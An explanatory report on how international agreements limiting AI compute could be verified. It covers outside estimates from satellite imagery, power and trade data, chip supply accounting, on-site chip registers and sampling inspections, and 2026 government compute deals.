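# International verification of AI compute and the effect of state-backed compute deals

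## What is being verified, and who would do it

Verifying AI compute means gathering and judging evidence of how much computing capacity a state or company has for AI and what it does with it. No treaty currently limits advanced AI. Researchers study verification because governments are unlikely to sign such a treaty if they cannot tell whether the other parties comply. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Some governments have begun to arrange the supply of AI chips between themselves, which affects who holds the chips and the records a verifier would need to see.

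An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell series is a well-known example. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with a heavy power supply, cooling equipment and fast internal networks. Developers use the chips to train models, which means feeding a very large amount of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers step by step, often for weeks or months. The same chips can also run a finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. A verifier can therefore use a chip count to assess what a site is capable of, but not to determine how it has been used.

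### Why compute is the usual object

An agreement could target something more directly tied to the danger, such as what a model is able to do, but even a model's own developers find many of its properties hard to verify. Because of this difficulty, *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board by a group of independent scientists, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check instead.

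They give five reasons. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires compute, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Compute is physical, and large quantities of it sit in large facilities that outsiders can find. A government can withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Engineers can measure compute, for example in operations per second. Few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90%.

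The last of the five reasons is the least secure because it depends on market conditions, which can change. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export policy at the time. Chips made in Chinese factories don't appear in TSMC's order book, however far behind the Chinese firms are.

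Withholding chips also does not fully cut off access to compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a developer can rent capacity in another country's data centre. This remote access requires no chip to cross a border. AsiaOne reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including access through overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

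### How large a training run is

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is a total in FLOP, and a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. One formula connects them:

**total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the rate a chip reaches when nothing delays it. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

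Suppose an agreement forbids unlicensed training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A developer would need about 12,900 chips to complete a run of exactly that size in 90 days, assuming each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. Each chip would then deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP over the whole run.

The peak and the utilisation are both assumptions. The peak is a round figure for a chip of roughly the Blackwell class, not a maker's rating. Makers quote several peaks for the same chip, with higher ones for less precise arithmetic, so negotiators would have to agree on which peak counts. Utilisation varies between runs, and the developer needs about 17,100 chips at 30% utilisation but about 10,300 at 50%.

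The length of the run matters more. A developer needs only about 3,200 chips if the run can take a year, but about 38,600 if it must finish in 30 days. A cap on the number of chips at a site therefore does not limit a run's total FLOP unless someone also monitors how long the chips work on it. An inspector can also use the formula to calculate the most computation a given number of chips could do in a given time. At full utilisation, 12,900 chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The inspector cannot tell from the chip count how far below that ceiling the chips stayed, or how much of the work was training.

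Thresholds set in FLOP also become outdated. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that no developer reaches when negotiators choose it may soon cover several. Wasil and colleagues still favour FLOP as a relatively straightforward measure, but acknowledge that no single metric is perfect.

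### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Wasil and colleagues define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. They want a violation to be detected very probably, and before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. They assume that one party is actively hiding something. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses a broader definition, the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and counts among the benefits that an honest party could demonstrate its own compliance. Detecting violations and demonstrating compliance call for different designs. A state that wants to prove its compliance will open its facilities and help to install meters, but a system that relies on such cooperation is weakest against a state with a secret data centre, which will not cooperate.

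Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information, such as power readings or customs records. Verification uses that information to judge whether a party is keeping its commitment. Enforcement is what the other parties do if they conclude that it is not, such as stopping further chip deliveries. Even if a verifier correctly finds a violation, enforcement will not follow unless a government is willing to act.

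Two more terms, correctness and completeness, come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. If a state declares three data centres with a total of 40,000 AI chips, inspectors who visit all three and count 40,000 chips have shown that the declaration is correct. They have not shown that it is complete, because there may be a fourth, undeclared site. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors must search places where the state claims to have nothing.

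Wasil and colleagues set out to detect two violations, which roughly match this distinction. One is an unauthorised training run, which may take place in a known data centre. The other is an unauthorised data centre, which may be hidden or may be a known one that has grown beyond an agreed limit.

### Three classes of method

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by whose agreement each one needs.

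| Class | Whose agreement it needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody's | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | The state under suspicion | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | The major makers of AI hardware | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting |

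A rival government can use the first class of methods now, and governments have long used such methods to check other kinds of agreement. The results are coarse. A government can estimate a site's compute from an estimate of the electricity that reaches it, but perhaps only well enough to expose large violations. To avoid detection, an operator can also bury a data centre or pump its heat into a large body of water.

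On-site access would provide much better evidence. Inspectors could establish the size of a data centre and the number of chips a factory produces. Production figures would help them check whether all chips are accounted for, since any hidden chips must have been made somewhere. They could also interview an AI developer's staff and audit its documents and training records. The hardware-dependent methods would build monitoring into the chips, which would automatically report their location or send a notification if used for a forbidden purpose.

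The classes overlap more than the table suggests. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would probably need chips that keep activity logs, as Wasil and colleagues note, so such an inspection depends on hardware as well as access. Whistleblowing is classed as needing nobody's consent, but a determined state can cut its engineers off from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as one remedy, though it is hard to see how those could happen without that state's permission.

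The ten do not include software, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board includes it in the form of audit trails that are difficult to falsify. The Board expects that verification would have to start with these trails and self-reporting, because sophisticated mechanisms on the chip would take a few years to develop and to spread across enough of the world's compute. Some recent chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which allows two parties to run agreed code on private inputs and learn only the result, but the Board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attacker. Experts disagree widely about hardware that would work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

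### Who would do it, and what existed in December 2026

A rival state can use national technical means alone, but for inspections the parties would have to admit either one another's officials or an international inspectorate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another option, which relies on the companies that rent out compute. A developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before releasing the capacity. At first this would apply only to large training runs. If the parties trust no third party, the Board considers verification hardware more promising, and it also mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard jointly.

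All of this was still a proposal in December 2026. The Board's brief is advisory and does not necessarily reflect the UN's position. Two sets of government commitments drew attention that autumn, one between the United States and China and one among American partners. Under the published terms, neither requires a state to admit inspectors.

After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and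 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that communication ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans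 in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

An incident channel, even a working one, would not amount to verification, because the receiving government learns only what the other chooses to send. It might still prompt useful groundwork. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which reports were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

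The commitment among American partners is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Ten governments signed it: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It is sometimes mistaken for a nine-government accord, partly because NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* relayed a Financial Times list that omits Singapore.

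The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavour, reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their respective policies, and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security and resilience. The text has no clause on inspection, declaring chip holdings or a common body with its own powers. It addresses theft and illicit transfer to hostile actors, and the signatories accept no limits on what they do with their own chips. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. Bean defends the grouping in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding and unfocused. China belongs to neither the grouping nor the accord, and its foreign ministry responded to the signing by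 objecting to closed and exclusive blocs.

### State-backed compute deals

In an ordinary commercial purchase, a company orders chips from a chipmaker or server supplier, or rents capacity from a cloud provider. If exports to the destination require a licence, the seller applies to its own government, which decides whether to grant one. The buyer's government need not be involved.

A state-backed compute deal is an agreement between two governments under which one licenses, supplies, finances or guarantees large amounts of AI compute for the other's country. The supplier state approves the release of the chips, and the host state is where they run. American deals with Gulf governments are the prominent cases. A licence alone does not make a sale a state-backed deal. Washington allows Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, for example, but such a sale is a commercial purchase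 unless the two governments have also agreed on the supply.

Whether a deal is commercial or state-backed affects who holds the evidence a verifier needs. In a commercial sale, the chip maker, the shipper and the data centre's operator hold most of the records of where the chips went and who uses them. In a state-backed deal, the supplier government can ask for some of those records as a condition of its approval. It can also ask the host government to promise to prevent diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a user or place that the approval did not allow. An outside verifier, whether an international inspectorate or a rival state, has no right to any of this evidence unless the two governments grant it.

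American policy on such deals was unsettled at the end of 2026. KJZZ reported that Trump said on 20 November that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and that he announced penalties for those that try. If that becomes policy, it will conflict with any deal in which an American company is to build the host state's data centre.

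## Estimating a country's compute from outside

A government with no right to enter another country's data centres can still estimate how much compute that country has. It can look for the buildings, or work out how many chips the makers have sold and where they went. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. A stock of one million H100-equivalents can do as much computing as one million H100s, whatever chips it consists of. A Blackwell-class chip with the peak speed assumed earlier counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents.

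### Satellite and thermal images

In satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, an analyst can identify the main parts of a large data centre: a big hall with a flat, pale roof, the substation that feeds it, rows of backup generators, and the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tries this on two known sites.

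The data-centre company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in October 2024. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The UAE matters here because the US Commerce Department decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the country. A rival government with no part in that arrangement can still follow the construction of such a site and use what it sees to check the company's claims.

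The other site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, used satellite images to estimate capacity. It counts the cooling towers and chillers, works out how much heat they could remove, and infers how much power the site can use. Its estimates for Colossus run from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The range is wide partly because the images don't show how fast the fans turn. The method estimates how much power the site could draw, so a half-empty hall with all its cooling in place would get the same estimate as a full one.

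In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the halls may look like any other large building. Missile silo fields are easier to find because few other things look like them. A researcher publicly identified one near Hami, China, in July 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York.

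At least one test has measured how reliably data centres can be detected in satellite images. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in these images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are a very small sample, and the test does not show how many warehouses the program would flag by mistake or how well it would find sites that someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

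They do offer a physical reason for a line somewhere near there: smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | How many similar sites there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this size |
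| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centres above this size |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers |

Thermal images might help, since the heat from thousands of chips is hard to hide, and Wasil and colleagues think infrared is particularly promising for concealed sites. There is little public evidence yet on how well this works. The satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2 only in March 2026, with an unusually sharp thermal resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal study of data centres as future research. Even a clear signal would show only that a building gives off a lot of heat, as many factories do.

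*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites and supply-chain checks together would probably be good at tracking the construction of an underwater site, but that a finished one would be much harder to find. According to the paper, data centres in ordinary industrial buildings are easier to conceal than underwater ones. Archived images partly make up for the difficulty of finding finished sites. An analyst who becomes suspicious of a building years later can check images from its construction, and those of the open foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

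### Electricity use

If each chip draws 2 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, then 10,000 chips draw 20 MW and 100,000 chips draw 200 MW.

A load of 20 MW would not stand out. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, or an average of 75 MW each. A site drawing 200 MW would be among any grid operator's biggest customers, and supplying it takes substations that are visible in satellite images. Some customers of that size would not be AI data centres, since the largest cryptocurrency mines reach 500 MW and aluminium smelters use power on the same scale.

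The pattern of a site's power use over the day narrows the list a little. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, whereas a data centre's load is high and nearly flat. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories that run around the clock have similar loads.

Converting power into compute adds another error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. OpenAI has disclosed a total capacity of 1.9 GW, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW each. An analyst who assumed 2 kW per H100-equivalent would get 950,000 and miss nearly half of OpenAI's compute. The ratio also changes as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate at which performance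 per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so a 200 MW site that replaces its chips with ones a year newer gains about 60% more compute without using more electricity.

The power readings also have to be obtained. Wasil and colleagues consider getting grid data through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten list energy monitoring as requiring the utility's cooperation, and relying on that cooperation seems more realistic for routine use. Neither approach covers a site that generates its own power if that power doesn't show up in grid data.

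### Trade records, money and documents

Customs records could give a more direct count of chips. A government adds up a country's declared imports of AI chips and compares the total with what the known data centres there could use. A large surplus would suggest an undeclared site. The count omits chips made inside the country. It also omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for China through 2025.

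Sales records cover more of the world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chipmakers' earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, then divides the chips among their owners using company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that the division also draws on capital spending and studies of individual data centres. The resulting table lists the chips' owners but not their locations. It also doesn't identify the chips' users, since most frontier developers rent the chips they train on.

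Financial intelligence deals with individual transactions. Banks in the United States already report suspicious payments to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a bank's report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. Such a report gives investigators a buyer and a sum of money to follow up, but it doesn't provide an estimate of a country's compute, and front companies can hide who the buyer is.

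Documents from the firms that build and supply data centres can be surprisingly specific. The Memphis utility published a satellite image marking two substations at Colossus, one of them planned for 150 MW. Later imagery showed a third substation of about the same size. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred from this another 150 MW of capacity, which the utility's announcement confirmed.

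Open sources have also worked in China, where operators disclose much less. Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai that listed more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 70% of the capacity was to go to a single state-owned site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The Decoder noted that the project documents did not reveal how the operators meant to obtain the chips. Such plans are evidence of intent, and far fewer chips may eventually arrive.

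*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, combines several such sources into an estimate for one country. It adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirty clusters of 100,000. Because the total includes capacity outside China, a treaty that limited the compute on a state's territory would need a different sum from one that limited the compute its companies can use.

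### Whistleblowers and spies

An insider may know things that no outside measurement would show, such as what a building is for. Governments can pay for this knowledge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It paid $83 million to three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds.

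*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because their success depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It says the same of national intelligence, and adds that third parties have trouble checking it. A government that uses a secret source to accuse a rival can rarely reveal that source to others. The paper still counts both methods among its six main layers of verification, and treats satellite images and open-source information only as supplements.

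### Supply accounting

A verifier can also start from the few chipmakers' output and subtract:

**unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips located**

If a verifier could account for 95% of a hypothetical stock of 20 million chips, the remaining 1 million would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

The published figures happen to be close to this. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock as 20.2 million, and 5% of that is 1.01 million. They write of chips, but ChinaTalk gives Epoch's total in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips will differ. The figure goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 Epoch's count was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

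In practice, outsiders have accounted for much less than 95%. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million (22%), it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 3 million, or 15% of the stock, though it looked only for large and visible sites.

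Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is reliable only if chips with a known owner are where the owner claims and the production total is right. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can exceed it. If production is 20 million chips, give or take 5%, and the verifier has located 19 million, the remainder could be from zero to 2 million.

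With the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents, so one million H100-equivalents would be enough for about thirty such runs at once. To rule out even one run, a verifier would have to account for all but 0.16% of the world's stock. Published sales estimates are far less precise than that, and the verifier would probably need a register of individual chips.

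### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. They consider the effects of active concealment highly uncertain and can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate was made for *Plan A*, the group's scenario for a verified US–China agreement, and appears in a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. At today's stock, the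 range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on modelling and judgement, and the group says its members had different intuitions about it. It covers only the diversion of the chips, and the secret project would still have to avoid discovery afterwards.

These figures fall short of what some treaty proposals require. One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor any group of more than about 16 H100s. Satellite detection starts to become unreliable once a group is as small as about 10,000 chips. An agreement with a threshold near 16 would have to rely on declarations and on control of new chips, because nobody could detect violations that small from outside.

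Such a search gets even harder if developers can spread training over many sites. Training usually happens in one place because the chips must exchange their adjustments to the model at almost every step, over very fast connections. Researchers are working on methods that exchange less data, which would allow distant sites to train one model together. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each could then replace one site of 100,000, and each would have about as much cooling equipment as a hotel. Small sites matter in total even without such methods. Epoch warns that data centres under 100 MW could add up to significant amounts of AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

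Spreading chips across many sites does not hide them from supply accounting, because 100,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the count wherever they are. It also requires leasing more buildings and means more people know something about the operation. But each site is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The case for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings therefore gets stronger as distributed training improves.

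That approach is weakest for chips sold before anyone kept careful count. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, its ownership data begin in 2022 and have weaker coverage before 2023. Owners also scrap or resell old chips without telling anyone, so a verifier who finds some missing can't tell whether they went to a recycler or to a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement controlled all new production, verifiers would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement took effect.

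If chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, three-year-old chips need about four times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. This helps verifiers because a large cluster of old chips is harder to power discreetly. But better algorithms are steadily reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so old chips may remain useful for longer than their speed suggests.

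### Which questions need entry

A rival government can establish from outside that a 200 MW data centre exists and roughly when it was built. It can also estimate how much compute the site might hold, with an error that may approach a factor of two, and put a wide range on the country's total. It can catch a declaration that is badly wrong, such as one that omits a large site visible in commercial satellite images.

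Satellite imagery can't show how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or whether they are training a model or answering requests. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made the point about chip number and type in late 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists, which is more optimistic about imagery in general, agrees that it can't reveal indoor hardware. Ownership and use are also hard to establish. Epoch says of its data-centre database that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. That is a serious gap for a state-backed deal, where the operator, the tenants and the owner of the chips may come from different countries.

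Outside observation also cannot show that a declaration is complete, because a failed search may only mean that the searchers missed something. Nuclear inspectors use satellite images for the more limited purposes of checking what states have declared and deciding where to send people. A government that finds a suspicious building but has no right to enter it has few ways to confirm or dismiss its suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, the accused state would have to let someone in to prove it.

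## Counting chips inside data centres

Once a state lets inspectors into its data centres, they can count its chips directly instead of inferring the number from cooling towers or electricity bills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written by Scher and Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how. MIRI argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants an international agreement to prevent this, but Scher and Thiergart say the report's views are their own. They set a demanding test by assuming that the inspected state holds the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating.

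### Declaration, register and visit

An inspection starts with the state declaring every data centre that houses AI chips and the number of chips in each. The state also requires owners to enter every chip in a register. A useful entry would give the chip's serial number, model, owner, building and rack. Owners update the register whenever they sell or move a chip. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the electronic system set out in American law for tracing individual packages of certain prescription drugs.

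The first version of the register would be the hardest to compile, because millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They still rate a register as highly feasible within a year. Few companies make the chips, so the compilers could check owners' reports against a few sales ledgers.

Inspectors then visit the declared sites. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year, with a fixed list of things to count, such as the warheads on a deployed missile. In a data centre, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors match chip identifiers to the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only approved models, check that its total computing power stays under the agreed limit, and look for signs that someone has altered the hardware.

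Operators should get as little notice of inspections as possible. With a week's warning, an operator whose hall is 500 chips short could borrow 500 from another site. Inspectors can make this harder by freezing transfers between sites when they announce a visit, or by visiting neighbouring sites on the same day.

Inspectors also need to know that each chip is the one in the register. Anyone can copy a serial number printed on a circuit board, and the operator's own software may report a false one. Some chips allow a better check. Nvidia's H100, for example, holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. A copy without the key can't produce a valid signature. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips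 would protect it from the most capable states.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a given share of the registered chips is missing, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is:

**P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − share missing)^sample**

If 1% of the chips are missing, each pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all 300 picks do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. If only 0.1% are missing, they need about 3,000 picks for the same chance. In general, the number of picks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share missing.

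The size of the stock hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a sample of 300 works about as well for 100,000 chips as for a million. But the amount of compute a given share represents does depend on the total. This example assumes a country with one million registered chips and uses the earlier figures for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Chips missing | Share | Random checks for 95% |
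|---|---|---|
| 12,900 (enough for the run in 90 days) | 1.29% | about 230 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3,200 (enough for the run in a year) | 0.32% | about 935 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If one check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours of inspector time and 3,000 take 500 hours. A team could manage either, and both would give far more precise results than estimates from outside, which can be off by hundreds of thousands of chips.

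The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole register. Suppose the million chips sit in 100 equal data centres, and the state has emptied one of them. A team that visits only ten sites has a 10% chance of picking the empty one, however many chips it checks at each. Drawing 300 chips at random from the register would send inspectors to about 95 sites, and the travel may well cost more than the counting.

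An honest state will also have missing chips. If 0.5% of its registered chips are away for repair or already scrapped, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The parties therefore need a procedure for explaining a missing chip, such as showing inspectors the broken one, before they treat its absence as a violation.

Sampling can test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because a chip missing from the register can't be drawn. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding challenge inspections, modelled on those for chemical weapons, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. These let inspectors check a particular building, but only if a party already suspects it.

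### Between visits

A count is valid for the day of the visit. To keep it valid, inspectors can leave seals and cameras behind.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors put seals on nuclear material, each with its own identifier, and check them for signs of opening at the next visit. Inspectors could seal servers or rack doors in the same way. But technicians open servers to repair them, so a broken seal will often have an innocent explanation. Cameras can help inspectors check that explanation. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own cameras and point them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or swaps one.

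Inspectors can also watch a data centre's exits. The parties would fence the site, route all equipment through a few doors and monitor those doors jointly. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Scher and Thiergart think that this would take under two years to set up at data centres, and that the existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could see the footage.

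At the next visit, the inspectors compare the register with a simple sum:

**expected chips = last count + arrivals − departures**

A site that had 40,000 chips, received 3,000 and sent away 1,000 should have 42,000, and inspectors draw their new sample from those 42,000. Each of the 1,000 chips sent away should also be at another registered site or on a list of chips that inspectors saw destroyed.

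These checks cost less when there are fewer sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centres. Companies and individuals could still own the chips and use them remotely. Only one of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review includes this idea, while seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations and five tamper-proof cameras.

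### New buildings and new chips

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design during construction, since some features are hard to inspect once concrete covers them. The same practice would suit data centres. An inspector with the plans could walk through the unfinished halls, count the rack positions and look for undeclared rooms, loading doors or network links.

The plans also give inspectors a maximum chip count to check later declarations against. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kW for each H100, a hall with 20 MW of power and cooling can run about 15,000 of them. An operator who declares 10,000 then has to explain the spare capacity. There may be a good reason, such as plans to expand or to install chips that use more power, but the inspectors know to return to that hall.

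The best way to make a count more complete is to start at the chip factories. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors there can register each chip before it reaches an owner with a reason to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Packaging is a convenient stage for counting because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for these chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, so inspectors can check the count against memory deliveries.

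Inspectors could first estimate a factory's output from its equipment. Wasil and colleagues note that a factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how many chips it can make. But that limit is loose, and a factory can hide chips by under-reporting how many work. Suppose it processes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each, and 80% of the chips work, giving 480,000 good chips. If it reports that only 75% work, it hides 30,000 good chips, enough for more than two of the 90-day runs. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing or count the rejects as the factory destroys them.

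Six of the eight proposals would track chip production in some form, but only three include factory inspections. Tracking would also have to cover China's chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible, but expect it to get easier if less advanced chips become good enough for violating an agreement.

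### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can also check where a chip is without sending anyone. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, which gives:

**maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2**

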